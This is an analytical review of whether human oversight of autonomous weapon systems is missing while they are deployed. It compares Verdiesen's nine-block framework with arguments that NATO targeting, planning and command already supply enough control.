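# Human oversight of weapon systems during deployment: where it is missing and how it could be supplied

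## Autonomous weapons, phases of use and kinds of control

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Weapons of roughly this kind date back at least to the Second World War. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), by the Dutch government's advisory councils on international affairs (AIV) and public international law (CAVV), describes a German acoustic torpedo from that war that ran for 400 metres after launch, then switched on microphones and steered towards the sound of a ship's propeller. Many warships now carry guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, because a human crew would be too slow.

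Before activating an autonomous weapon, people test it, decide when to use it and set its limits. Afterwards they look at what it hit. In between, the weapon runs on its own, sometimes for seconds and sometimes for hours. States, soldiers and scholars disagree about whether anyone needs to watch it during this time or be able to change what it does, and if so, who.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

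Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends only on how it selects and attacks targets. A drone that can refuel itself in mid-air but fires only on a person's command is not an autonomous weapon. To select a target, an autonomous weapon's software compares signals from its sensors with criteria that people wrote beforehand, and acts on a match. AIV and CAVV stress that this is not a decision in the human sense.

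Weapons are usually classified by human involvement in the "loop", the process of choosing a target and attacking it. With a human in the loop, a person picks the target and the weapon carries out the attack, as a Tomahawk cruise missile does. With a human on the loop, the weapon picks its own targets while a person watches and can intervene, as with the Goalkeeper gun on Dutch frigates and the Patriot air-defence missile. With a human out of the loop, the weapon picks its own targets and nobody can stop an attack after activation. The councils' example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that flies a search pattern over a set area and attacks enemy radars there. Its operators know the type of target, the area and the time limit, but not which radars it will hit.

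The categories are less distinct than they look. A Patriot engagement can end so quickly that the person on the loop cannot prevent a wrong shot and can only shut the system down afterward. AIV and CAVV distinguish a narrow loop, in which the weapon itself selects and attacks targets, from a wider one that includes planning. People can be absent from the narrow loop and still control the wider one by setting objectives and choosing targets and weapons.

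Under the councils' own strict definition, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets that match predefined criteria, after a human has decided to deploy it on the understanding that "an attack, once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention". Only weapons with the human out of the loop meet this definition, so it includes the Harpy but not the Goalkeeper or the Patriot.

Other definitions differ on which weapons count as autonomous. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collected twelve that states and international organisations had put forward between 2012 and 2020. The Netherlands had adopted its councils' wording. China listed the impossibility of termination among an autonomous weapon's basic features. France required a total absence of human supervision, with no link to the chain of command, and added that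 no such weapon existed yet. The United States, by contrast, expressly included weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they can select and engage targets without further human input.

Taddeo and Blanchard side with the wider approach because, they argue, autonomy means that a system does not need human intervention, which does not imply that people are unable to intervene. Their definition is therefore based on what the machine can do. It must at least be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, in a changing environment, without another agent directly intervening. (A landmine fails this test, since it only reacts to a trigger.) It must also serve to exert physical force, and be able to identify, select or attack a target by itself. Whether a human is in, on or out of the loop after deployment depends on how people operate the weapon and is not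 part of the definition. Their definition omits two elements of the Dutch one, the criteria fixed in advance and the human decision to deploy. This is a real loss, because a commander could be held responsible for either.

Diplomats have also been moving towards the wider approach. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) negotiates under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to the UN transcript of the group's 2026 session, the description covers any system that has this capability when someone uses it. It includes a weapon sent against a class of targets if the system itself determines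 which objects in that class to attack, but may not include one sent against a particular formation that personnel have picked out. In an August 2026 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross called the description workable, treated it as the foundation for every other provision, and urged states not to narrow it (ICRC, 2026).

Under the narrow Dutch definition, nobody can stop an attack under way, because a weapon that allowed this would not count as autonomous. The wider definition leaves the possibility of intervention to design and policy, so it is more useful for discussing oversight. Some of the central literature nevertheless starts from the narrow definition. In *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a dissertation written with the support of the Royal Netherlands Army, Verdiesen (2024) reasons that nobody can intervene once an autonomous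 weapon is launched, and partly for that reason focuses on oversight where others focus on control.

"Semi-autonomous" has also been used in different senses. In 2015 the Dutch councils AIV and CAVV used it for weapons with a human in the loop. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), their update of that report, uses it for any autonomous weapon over which people keep some control, and "fully autonomous" for those over which they keep none.

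### Two clocks, three layers

Most frameworks divide the use of a weapon into the periods before, during and after deployment, but "deployment" has two meanings. Armies deploy on a mission, which is a military operation that lasts days, months or years and may involve many weapons. They also deploy a single weapon, which is then in operation from its release or activation until its attack ends or someone recovers it.

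Suppose a state sends troops abroad for 180 days to protect a supply road. Each night an armed drone patrols the road for three hours, searches for vehicles carrying rocket launchers and attacks those that match its criteria. The same events fall into different phases depending on which period is being divided, such as the whole deployment or a single flight.

| What happens | On the mission's clock | On the weapon's clock |
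| --- | --- | --- |
| The government approves the mission and its rules of engagement (orders on when, where and how the force may use weapons) | Before | Before |
| An officer enters tonight's search area, target type and time limit | During | Before |
| The drone flies, searches and attacks | During | During |
| Staff study last night's recording and tighten the target criteria | During | After one flight, before the next |
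| Parliament receives an evaluation of the whole mission | After | After |

The drone in this example operates for 540 of the mission's 4,320 hours, or one hour in eight. A supervisor could visit the headquarters every morning for six months, inspect every recording and order changes. This would be oversight during the mission, but it would not affect a drone while it was in the air. Two people who disagree about whether oversight exists "during deployment" may therefore both be right, if one means the whole mission and the other means only the hours when the drone is operating.

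A smaller ambiguity concerns which moment counts as the launch. The Dutch definition concerns an attack that people cannot stop once it has been launched, while Verdiesen writes of the launch of the weapon. The two moments nearly coincide for a missile, but the patrol drone might search for two and a half hours before its first attack. Operators who can recall the drone during the search, but not in the last few seconds before an attack, have much more control than operators who cannot reach it at all.

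The Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, or nine-block framework for short, combines the three phases with three layers to give nine blocks. The technical layer is the weapon, here the drone with its sensors and software. The socio-technical layer covers the people who operate and command the weapon, such as the officer who enters the search area, and how they interact with it. The governance layer covers the institutions that supervise those people, such as ministries, parliaments, courts and international bodies.

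### Control, oversight and accountability

Control is the power to direct or change what a weapon or its user does. The officer who sets a drone's search area has some control, as do the general who can ground the drone and the legislature that writes the law on its use. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Bovens uses "control" in this broad sense, to mean having power over someone's conduct, and includes orders, directives, laws and financial incentives among its tools.

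Busuioc's *Accountability, Control and Independence*, a study of European Union agencies, classifies control by when it occurs. Busuioc calls the body that delegates a task the "principal" and the body that receives it the "agent". Ex ante control sets the agent's powers and limits in advance. Under ongoing control, the principal steers the agent directly after delegating the task, which leaves the agent less freedom than the original mandate gave. In ex post control, the agent reports on its actions afterwards and others evaluate them. For the drone, the limits that the officer enters before take-off are ex ante control, an order that redirects it in mid-flight is ongoing control, and an inquiry into a strike is ex post control.

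Busuioc also uses the term "discretion" for the freedom that ongoing control takes away. It is a grant of authority that specifies the goal and leaves the particular actions open. An officer who tells the drone what kind of vehicle to look for and then leaves it alone for three hours has granted it something like discretion. The officer has exercised ex ante control but no ongoing control, even though the drone pursues a goal set by a human throughout the flight.

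Busuioc's interviews show that written mandates were a poor guide to how much agencies were steered. The European Commission generally had one formal vote on an agency's management board, but board members told her that the Commission could block a proposal by signalling, often in a preparatory meeting, that it would not fund it. A manual that gives an operator the power to abort an attack likewise does not show that the operator has the time or information to do so. The comparison is limited because informal pressure can influence an agency director, but a drone without a data link cannot receive any instructions.

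Accountability is narrower than control. Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need only be possible, and they can be informal, such as pressure on a minister to resign. Publishing the drone's footage on a website would be transparency, but it would not amount to accountability unless a particular forum could question the people responsible. Bovens's actors are people or organisations, so a forum cannot hold the drone itself to account, even though a commander can control it.

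On this definition, accountability concerns past conduct. It can also influence conduct in advance, because people who expect to be questioned adjust what they do, and Bovens counts this as part of its purpose. A commander who knows that a parliamentary committee will study each strike may well set tighter limits on the next flight, but this affects the drone only through those limits. Bovens describes accountability as one form of control and says that many other forms involve no accountability. For example, an order controls what people do without requiring anyone to explain their conduct.

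Oversight means watching and checking conduct against agreed norms, with the right to demand correction or an account. It differs from control in that the overseer need not have direct power over the conduct. A legal adviser who follows a drone's video and can require the commander to call off the flight is overseeing it, while the commander, who gives the order, is controlling it. Oversight also differs from accountability in its timing. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, an introduction to the subject, allows that a forum can monitor an actor during the conduct, but places accountability proper after the event. Oversight could therefore, in principle, take place while a weapon is in the air, but its effect would depend on control. If nobody can send commands to the drone in flight, the adviser can at most prevent the next flight.

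### The question and three answers to it

Views differ on whether human oversight is missing while autonomous weapons are in use and, if it is, how it could be supplied. One view is that it is missing, because no independent institution monitors such a weapon during deployment and no person steers it if it is fully autonomous. Another is that military planning and command already supply the control that matters, because people decide the target, place, time and choice of weapon before releasing it. A third is that a human must be able to supervise the weapon and stop it while it operates, and that armed forces should not use weapons that make this impossible.

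## The view that oversight is missing during deployment

The most developed case for this view is the nine-block framework, which Verdiesen devised with her dissertation supervisors, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum. It responds to the debate on meaningful human control, the disputed standard that people must keep enough control over force to be responsible for it. They object that much of this debate concerns whether one operator understands one machine and can direct it. In her dissertation, Verdiesen examines three attempts from 2021 to 2023 to turn the standard into practical requirements, and finds that all three deal with people and machines but leave out the institutions above them.

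Those institutions matter because accountability needs somebody who can watch conduct, discuss it and verify it. Verdiesen also borrows the political philosopher Robert Goodin's idea that a person responsible for an outcome must make sure that some process will bring it about, check from time to time that the process still works, and change it if it does not. An officer who sets a drone's limits and then has no contact with it for three hours can choose a suitable process before take-off, but cannot check or change it until the drone lands.

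### What each block requires

The three layers come from Van den Berg's 2015 model of cyberspace, and control means something different in each. In the technical layer, engineers treat control as a feedback loop, in which a device compares its output with a goal and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does. In the socio-technical layer, control is one agent's power over another's behaviour. In the governance layer, it is supervision by institutions. The blocks are numbered from left to right, starting with the governance layer in the top row.

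Block 1 requires forums and clear roles before deployment, so everyone knows who will have to give an account and who will receive it. Block 3 requires a review afterwards, in which a forum can demand an account and punish whoever gives a bad one. Verdiesen searched the literature for block 2, governance during deployment, and found nothing.

In the middle row, operators must set the right limits and understand what the weapon can and cannot do before deployment (block 4). While the weapon is running, they must understand it and interact with it well enough to supervise it (block 5). Afterwards, they must be able to inspect and account for its behaviour (block 6).

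The bottom row covers the weapon, which must be able to receive the right input, such as the boundaries of a search area (block 7), and must have a feedback mechanism that reliably compares results with goals (block 8). After deployment, people must be able to verify and understand the weapon's output and the processes behind it (block 9).

Verdiesen then fills in the same grid twice more, once with the instruments the Dutch armed forces use for weapons in general and once for autonomous weapons.

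| Block | From the literature | Dutch military instruments | Autonomous weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Governance, before | Supervision in advance | Mission mandate | Mission mandate |
| 2. Governance, during | **Empty** | Targeting process | **Empty** |
| 3. Governance, after | Review | Post-mission review | Post-mission review |
| 4. Socio-technical, before | Control in advance | Rules of engagement | Rules of engagement |
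| 5. Socio-technical, during | Ongoing control | Forward air control | **Empty** |
| 6. Socio-technical, after | Accountability | After-action report | After-action report |
| 7. Technical, before | Input | Weapon control status | Target criteria set by a person |
| 8. Technical, during | Feedback mechanism | Guided missiles (or fire-and-forget weapons) | The weapon's own feedback loop |
| 9. Technical, after | Output | Battle damage assessment | Battle damage assessment |

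### The Dutch instruments

Before troops leave, the UN or NATO sets out a mission's tasks in a political document called the mission mandate. It contains nothing specific about the use of weapons. The rules of engagement build on the mandate, and commanders also settle who commands whom and which area the force is responsible for. The weapon control status is more specific. Staff deliberate and then set the level of control that people will have over a particular weapon.

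During the mission, the force works through the targeting process, a planning cycle that runs from the commander's objectives to the assessment of an attack. A forward air controller, who directs aircraft onto targets, can control the release of a weapon more or less tightly. After launch, some guided missiles still respond to control, but most weapons are fire-and-forget and have no feedback loop.

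A battle damage assessment then establishes whether the attack had its intended effect and what else it damaged. The results go into an after-action report, which the force files after every use of a weapon and sends through the military police to the public prosecution office. When the mission is over, parliament receives an evaluation, which also appears online and mentions the rules of engagement and how often the force used its weapons. A second evaluation follows five years later only if the government asks for it.

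Lessons inform later planning more easily in the lower rows than in the top one. The armed forces can change their rules of engagement after reading their own reports. Dutch evaluations often do not affect the next mandate, perhaps because the UN or NATO writes the mandate while the Netherlands carries out the evaluation. Verdiesen recommends trying to use these evaluations to inform later mandates.

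The instruments in the top row follow the timescale of the mission, while those in the bottom row follow that of the weapon. "During deployment" can therefore mean half a year in block 2 and the flight of one missile in block 8.

### What changes when the weapon is autonomous

Verdiesen describes even the most independent of these weapons as having only executive autonomy, the freedom to choose the means to a goal that someone else has set. People still write the mandate, the rules of engagement and the target criteria, and they can still inspect the damage and report on it, so the "before" and "after" columns keep their entries. The weapon runs its own feedback loop in block 8.

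Block 5 loses its entry because nobody controls the weapon's particular actions after launch. The officer who sends out a patrol drone knows only what kind of truck it will look for, whereas a forward air controller who clears an aircraft to bomb a truck knows which truck it is. AIV and CAVV observed in 2015 that the definitive decision to use force has moved earlier, to when a commander deploys and activates the weapon.

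Block 2 is emptied for a different reason. No independent institution monitors what the drone does, although the Dutch armed forces would presumably still use their targeting process to plan its flights. Verdiesen presents both gaps as arising when autonomy is introduced. This is convincing for block 5 but not for block 2, which was already empty in the version drawn from the literature, before autonomous weapons were considered. The targeting process is also no more independent when it leads to an ordinary artillery strike, so if there is a governance gap, it exists for conventional weapons as well.

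Autonomy could still make the lack of an outside observer more serious. A pilot or a forward air controller can refuse to attack, and can testify later about what they saw. When a drone attacks on its own, there may be no one who can do either.

### How one gap weakens other blocks

On Verdiesen's account, the gap in block 2 leads to gaps in blocks 5, 6 and 3. Suppose the patrol drone destroys a truck and the officer in charge reports that the truck was carrying a rocket launcher. No institution was following the operation, so nobody outside the unit knows whether the officer supervised the drone properly, and any shortcomings in block 5 can persist. When the officer accounts for the strike in block 6, the forum has no independent way to confirm the report. The review in block 3 then relies on the same unconfirmed report.

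This chain is plausible, but it rests on reasoning rather than cases. The dissertation says only that the gap "may" weaken block 5 and "could" weaken block 3, though it states the effect on block 6 without a hedge. The step from block 2 to block 6 also seems to depend more on good evidence than on someone watching live. If the drone made a recording that its unit could not alter, a prosecutor could compare it with the officer's report even if nobody had watched the flight.

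An invented example elsewhere in the dissertation suggests the same. An armed drone is guarding soldiers who are clearing a road of explosives. It is allowed to attack people whom its facial recognition software identifies as members of an opposing group with 99 per cent confidence. It finds three people behind a rock and attacks. The after-action review shows that the software was 100 per cent confident about two of them but only 97 per cent confident about the third. An outside audit then shows that the drone attacked because the software applied the threshold to the group's average, which was exactly 99 per cent.

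The investigators in this story find the fault without monitoring during the flight, so blocks 6 and 3 can work while block 2 is empty. But they find it only after the drone has attacked a person it should not have attacked. The example therefore supports oversight during operation as a way to prevent harm, which is a different argument from the one about unverifiable reports.

### The accountability gaps

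Verdiesen links the empty blocks to accountability gaps, in which nobody can properly answer for what a weapon did. There is one for each layer:

- A technical gap arises when a system's design makes it impossible to retrieve information about its decisions, so operators cannot give a meaningful account of what happened.
- A socio-technical gap arises when an expert could make sense of the system's behaviour but its operators lack the skill or knowledge to do so. They may also lack the motivation, if nobody is going to ask them.
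- A governance gap arises when operators, commanders or engineers could explain themselves but no institution presses them to. It also leaves junior personnel without protection when the fault lies in decisions or omissions higher up.

The dissertation matches the governance gap with block 2 and the socio-technical gap with block 5, but neither match is very close. Block 5 is empty because nobody can direct the weapon, whereas the socio-technical gap is mainly about whether operators can interpret it. An operator could understand a drone's behaviour and still be unable to stop it. The governance gap is about whether an institution demands an account, and Dutch prosecutors and military courts can do that after a strike. An empty block 2 causes this gap only if the lack of monitoring leaves the prosecutors and courts without the facts they need.

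None of the framework's empty blocks corresponds to the technical gap, perhaps because the framework records only whether an instrument exists, not how well it works. Block 9 is supposed to let people understand the processes behind a weapon's output. The Dutch instrument listed there is the battle damage assessment, which measures destruction. It could show that the drone destroyed a farm truck without showing why the software mistook the truck for a rocket carrier. By the framework's own standard, block 9 seems at best half full for an autonomous weapon.

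### How much of the gap comes from the definition

Verdiesen adopts the narrow Dutch definition of 2015, which excludes any weapon whose attack people can still stop. That definition made the result for block 5 almost inevitable.

Verdiesen prefers this definition because it mentions target criteria fixed in advance and a human decision to deploy, both of which she considers imperative for responsible military use. Neither reason requires the clause about attacks that cannot be stopped. Without that clause, block 5 would be empty for some autonomous weapons but not for others. The dissertation concludes that Taddeo and Blanchard's wider definition has limited implications for the research because it leaves out the two elements. But the implications for block 5 are large, because the wider definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

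Verdiesen, citing Busuioc, describes "ongoing control" as direct control that specifies an agent's goals but not its specific actions. By this definition, anyone who gives an autonomous weapon a goal exercises ongoing control, so block 5 is filled. But the dissertation treats the block as empty because nobody controls the weapon's specific actions. That argument works only on a stricter reading that requires somebody to steer the weapon after launch.

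The definition explains only part of the gap. Verdiesen also considers partially autonomous weapons, which can respond to an operator, and calls it an open question how effectively people could supervise them and intervene, given their complexity and speed. Block 5 might be empty in practice even for a weapon with a working abort button, if the operator never has time to press it. The framework does not provide the evidence about particular weapons and crews needed to settle this.

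AIV and CAVV revised their position in a 2022 update. They concluded that armed forces cannot lawfully use fully autonomous weapons, which operate without human control, and urged the government to pursue an explicit ban. They thought semi-autonomous weapons could be lawful under meaningful human control, and wanted that control at every stage from design to deployment. The weapons they would ban may not be the same as those in their 2015 definition, since they now also refer to systems that learn their own rules. If they are roughly the same, a state that followed the advice would keep only the weapons for which block 5 can be filled.

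The Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022), a letter to parliament, accepted the recommendation of a ban but warned that a definition that was too broad might outlaw the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, while one that was too narrow might have little effect. States had not agreed on a definition or on where partial autonomy ends and full autonomy begins.

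The ministers also wrote that people can exercise control in different phases of a weapon's life, and that the amount required depends on the situation. Defence against a missile on the open sea calls for different limits from a chaotic fight in a densely populated area. If that is right, an empty block 5 might be acceptable for a gun that fires at missiles over empty water but not for a drone that searches a town.

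### Whether the overseer must be independent

The dissertation gives two accounts of block 2. When introducing the Dutch instruments, it states that the targeting process "fills the void" there. In discussing future work, it states that the targeting process governs the use of weapons during deployment, but that an oversight mechanism "seems to be missing". These statements are compatible only if the second uses "oversight" in a stricter sense that requires an independent overseer.

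Verdiesen's reason for the stricter sense is that the armed forces run the targeting process themselves, and no outside institution monitors it or calls on them to reflect on their values during an operation. She compares them to engineers, who also have no institution that regularly makes them consider the values in their designs. Soldiers who break the law may have to answer to a military court, but only afterwards.

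Still, the framework's description of the governance layer does not require an overseer to be independent. The dissertation draws on De Wet's classification of oversight over international institutions, which includes a vertical kind, where a parent body controls the body below it and can impose sanctions. By analogy, a defence ministry that checked on an operation in progress would be overseeing it. The neighbouring blocks do not require independence either. NATO can write the mandate for a mission that it also commands, and block 1 still has an entry.

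How much independence matters probably depends on what the oversight is for. It matters a lot for verifying what happened, because the people in the targeting process took part in the decision to attack and have reason to defend it. Speed and authority seem more important for catching a mistake before it does harm, so a commander who can recall the drone would be more useful than an independent inspector who cannot.

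Another weakness of the Dutch entry in block 2, unrelated to independence, is that planners may have no contact with a particular drone between its take-off and its landing, even though the targeting process continues throughout a mission. Much of that process takes place before anyone releases a weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) similarly criticise what they call the Dutch or "wider loop" approach, which places meaningful human control at the planning stage, as overly permissive. They are discussing control, but planning that ends before a flight cannot provide oversight of the flight either.

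As long as block 5 stayed empty, an independent monitor in block 2 could only watch an attack and record it. The record would strengthen blocks 6 and 3 by helping later forums establish the facts, but it would not help the people under attack.

### How strong the evidence is

Block 2 is empty in the first version of the framework because Verdiesen found no process to put there when she reviewed the literature in philosophy, political science, public management, constitutional law and several other fields. She found a candidate when she looked at Dutch military practice, so a gap in academic writing is weak evidence of a gap in what armed forces do. The Dutch instruments are better evidence, but only about the Netherlands, and other countries may have instruments that the Dutch lack.

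The dissertation adds three expert interviews with four people. A professor at Delft commented on the framework's academic relevance. In the other two interviews, a researcher at the Dutch aerospace centre NLR who had served in the air force and two operators from the air force's drone squadron discussed how crews plan, fly and evaluate current drone missions. The dissertation does not describe any of the four as working for a parliament, a court or an inspectorate, although people who do would have the most relevant experience for assessing a claim that an institution is missing.

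Verdiesen acknowledges that she lacked the time to validate the framework with a structured scientific method. She did revise it after showing it to academic, military and industry experts, and parts of the work went through peer review at journals. She applied it to only one case, an armed drone in a tactical setting, and warns that an operational or strategic setting might reveal other problems. She also does not claim to know whether it applies to other fields in which people use autonomous systems.

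Verdiesen's proposed remedy, the Glass Box method, also leaves the deployment period uncovered. The method checks an opaque system by comparing its observable inputs and outputs with norms that people set beforehand. She tested it in a computer simulation of a surveillance drone's mission, assuming that nobody could communicate with the drone in flight. The simulation therefore covers planning before the flight and evaluation after it, and she leaves monitoring during the flight to future work.

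The framework includes three suggested starting points for a repair: a process for monitoring the weapon in block 2, a mechanism for ongoing human control in block 5, or a technical mechanism in block 8 that controls the weapon's goal.

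## The view that planning and command already supply control

People who hold this view argue that human control over force lies mainly in the decisions made before a weapon is activated. Humans have never had much control over a weapon on its way, they say, even when it was an ordinary bomb. They therefore think that people who use the nine-block framework look for control in the wrong place. If they are right, autonomy reduces human control less than it seems to.

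### One target through six phases

Their main evidence is the targeting process. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes NATO's version, drawing on doctrine, training courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. First, the North Atlantic Council, the political body where every NATO member has a representative, decides to intervene, sets broad aims and approves categories of target. The joint force commander and staff then work through six phases, which can overlap or repeat.

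Suppose the aim is to stop rocket attacks on a supply road, and the target is a military compound where the opposing force keeps its launchers.

| Phase | Who acts | What they settle about the compound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Objectives | Joint force commander, with the air, land and sea commanders | The force will reduce rocket fire on the road, within the council's limits |
| 2. Target development | Intelligence staff, legal advisers, a coordination board, then the joint force commander | The compound does hold launchers, is a lawful target and goes on the priority list |
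| 3. Capabilities analysis | Weapons specialists | Two satellite-guided bombs should destroy it, and an attack at night should endanger the fewest civilians |
| 4. Assignment | Joint force commander | The air component gets the task and must attack at night |
| 5. Planning and execution | The air unit's planners and commander, then the pilot | Route, direction of attack and moment of release |
| 6. Assessment | Analysts | Whether the bombs destroyed the launchers, what else they damaged and whether to attack again |

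In Phase 2, one of the longest, analysts first check that the intelligence about the compound is correct. Staff then ask whether an attack would serve the commander's aims, whether the law and the rules of engagement allow it, how politically sensitive the compound is and what would happen if they left it alone. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, adds that if several targets would give a similar military advantage, planners are legally required at this point to choose the one they expect to endanger civilians least. A board that includes legal advisers and representatives of the participating nations discusses the compound, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends it.

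Nobody releases a weapon before phase 5. Autonomous weapons also enter the process only in that phase because, as SIPRI (2025) notes, their role is limited to carrying out the mission. On this account, people have selected the target long before any machine acts.

### Distributed control

*Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post by Ekelhof, describes an F-16 pilot's role in attacking a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The pilot has the coordinates, a description of the target and an estimate of the likely damage to civilians. The pilot flies within range, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses a switch. The pilot will probably never see the compound in that weather, gathers no intelligence about it and carries out no legal analysis. Their confidence that the attack is lawful depends largely on trust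 in their superiors and their equipment.

It is hard to say whether this pilot exercises meaningful human control. The campaign group Article 36, which introduced the term, holds that pressing a fire button in response to a computer's indication, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", is not enough. Some routine air strikes would fail that test. One could answer that the pilot passes by knowingly releasing a particular weapon at a known target, but then the test is very easy for the person at the switch to pass.

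Commanders, analysts, lawyers, weapons specialists and pilots each control part of the attack, which Ekelhof calls distributed control. She therefore thinks one should ask whether the military organisation as a whole, rather than the pilot, controls the critical decisions. Her later article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), concludes from military practice that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe what people do. But in the ICRC post she allows that the concept could help mark the threshold of acceptable behaviour if people apply it to the whole process.

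Some independent evidence supports looking beyond the final decision to fire. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, examined recent military operations for lessons about autonomous weapons and civilians. It found that control over that decision would not protect civilians adequately, and recommended a wider "safety net" that draws on targeting, policy and testing. This is good evidence that control at the last moment is not sufficient, but it does not show that such control is unnecessary, which a defender of the second view must show.

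### Munitions that nobody can recall

Older weapons support the stronger claim. Nobody can call back a bullet, a shell or most bombs, so the law has long judged the person who decided to fire.

Roorda argues more generally that every use of force has a moment after which people can no longer influence its direct violent effects, and that autonomy only changes when that moment comes. For a sniper, it comes when they pull the trigger. For a cruise missile that accepts new instructions in flight, it comes some time after launch, when reprogramming is no longer feasible. For a vehicle that searches an area for enemy tanks and fires when it recognises one, it comes when somebody launches the vehicle.

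The person who lets an attack pass that point must be satisfied that its effects will be lawful. Roorda lists what they need to know:

- the situation at the time;
- how the weapon should behave;
- how the situation could change before the weapon takes effect;
- how accurate the intelligence is;
- what the law and their orders require.

If commanders know too little, they can limit the types of target, shrink the area, shorten the time between decision and effect, gather more intelligence or choose another weapon. If doubts remain, they must postpone or cancel the attack. Roorda also notes that although a more sophisticated weapon could handle more complicated missions, commanders may restrict it more tightly because they understand it less well.

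*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) applies similar reasoning to mistakes. An autonomous anti-tank weapon might attack a civilian construction vehicle that resembles a tank. That risk would not make the weapon unlawful in general, but could make its use unlawful where such vehicles are working. The article also relies on the Rendulic rule, which comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War. Under this rule, courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. NATO doctrine, which Roorda quotes, adds that recklessness, negligence and "willful blindness" are no excuse.

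Wood (2026) turns this into a philosophical argument that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can reach it after launch. He compares such a weapon to an office thermostat that adjusts itself to its owner's body temperature and accepts new settings only early in the morning. One day a colleague whose medical condition makes cold dangerous is coming to a meeting, but the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. Wood argues that the owner still controlled the thermostat and is at fault for forgetting about the colleague.

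The comparison works because the owner could have remembered the meeting in the morning. If the colleague had turned up unannounced, the owner would have done nothing wrong, but the colleague might still have fallen ill. Limits that people set in advance can therefore make clear who is responsible without preventing the harm. Whether that is enough depends on whether control is meant to assign responsibility or to protect people, and Wood's argument is much stronger on assigning responsibility.

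### Human judgment and human command

Some states base their policies on human judgment rather than intervention. The United States requires that its weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Heller (2023) points out that the US definition of an autonomous weapon includes systems without an operator override, so people can exercise the required judgment before launch.

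The legal argument for this view is that the law of armed conflict addresses the people who plan and decide on attacks. Roorda argues that the law requires a lawful result, whether that result comes from the weapon's own abilities or from the way people use it. A weapon that cannot distinguish a tank from a bulldozer may therefore be lawful in an empty desert. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* also argues that commanders already have a legal duty to gather information about the target, the place and the weapon's effects, so calling this "meaningful human control" adds nothing.

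Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing the term altogether with "meaningful human command". They base the idea on mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the subordinate works out how to proceed. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, had already used the phrase differently, for instructions that a person writes before an operation, modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they became unable to decide.

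They give two military reasons for the change. Constant supervision needs a constant data link, which an enemy can jam or attack. Waiting for a person also slows the weapon, and armed forces want autonomy for its speed.

Their only worked example is a fictional rescue. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses one and orders the vehicle to report any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, but it does not get through at first, so the vehicle takes the detour without waiting for a reply. The commander approves the detour once the message arrives.

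This rule makes sense for an ambulance, because a wounded soldier may die if it stops and waits. But a weapon that followed the same rule would exceed its limits just when nobody could reach it. A weapon that loses contact can usually hold its fire, which is a much safer default even though it may mean missing a military opportunity.

The case also involves a lot of contact. The commander picks the route, acknowledges a change of speed on the way and confirms the detour, and Hepworth and colleagues list two-way communication as one of their three main requirements. They describe something closer to light supervision than to an unsupervised mission, so their proposal supports the second view less than its name suggests.

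The analogy with human subordinates also has limits. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not carry over to machines. Unlike a vehicle, a lieutenant who exceeds an order can explain why to a superior or a court, and may be punished. Hepworth and colleagues would hold the military unit as a whole accountable, which leaves open who in the unit would answer for what a machine does without orders.

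### Whether targeting is oversight during deployment

Over the timescale of a mission, the targeting process does count as oversight during deployment. Legal advisers check proposed attacks against agreed norms, the commander can refuse them, and the results of one attack inform the next. If analysts found that the bombs had also hit a neighbouring clinic, the commander could tighten the limits before the following night.

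Planning and command mostly do not supply control between a weapon's release and its impact, because the first four phases of the targeting process and the planning part of phase 5 end before release, and phase 6 begins after impact.

Verdiesen objects that the armed forces run the process themselves, which is mostly but not entirely true. The North Atlantic Council is a political body outside the force, and according to Roorda the commander must return to it for approval before attacking a kind of target it has not yet approved. National representatives also sit on the coordination board. These are real outside checks during a mission. But the council approves categories of target and does not monitor individual attacks, and the board advises the commander, who makes the final decision. The objection therefore holds for verifying a particular strike, whatever the weapon.

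### Where the process is thin

Ekelhof's account is mainly about deliberate targeting, in which staff have time to prepare. She reports that NATO members ran out of prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans in the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State. Once the prepared targets run out, forces have to react to targets as they appear, with less time for each check.

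Her analysis also leaves out self-defence, where there is little time to plan and no elaborate targeting process. The six phases therefore do not supply control over the Patriot or the guns that protect ships from missiles, which are among the most familiar weapons with autonomous functions.

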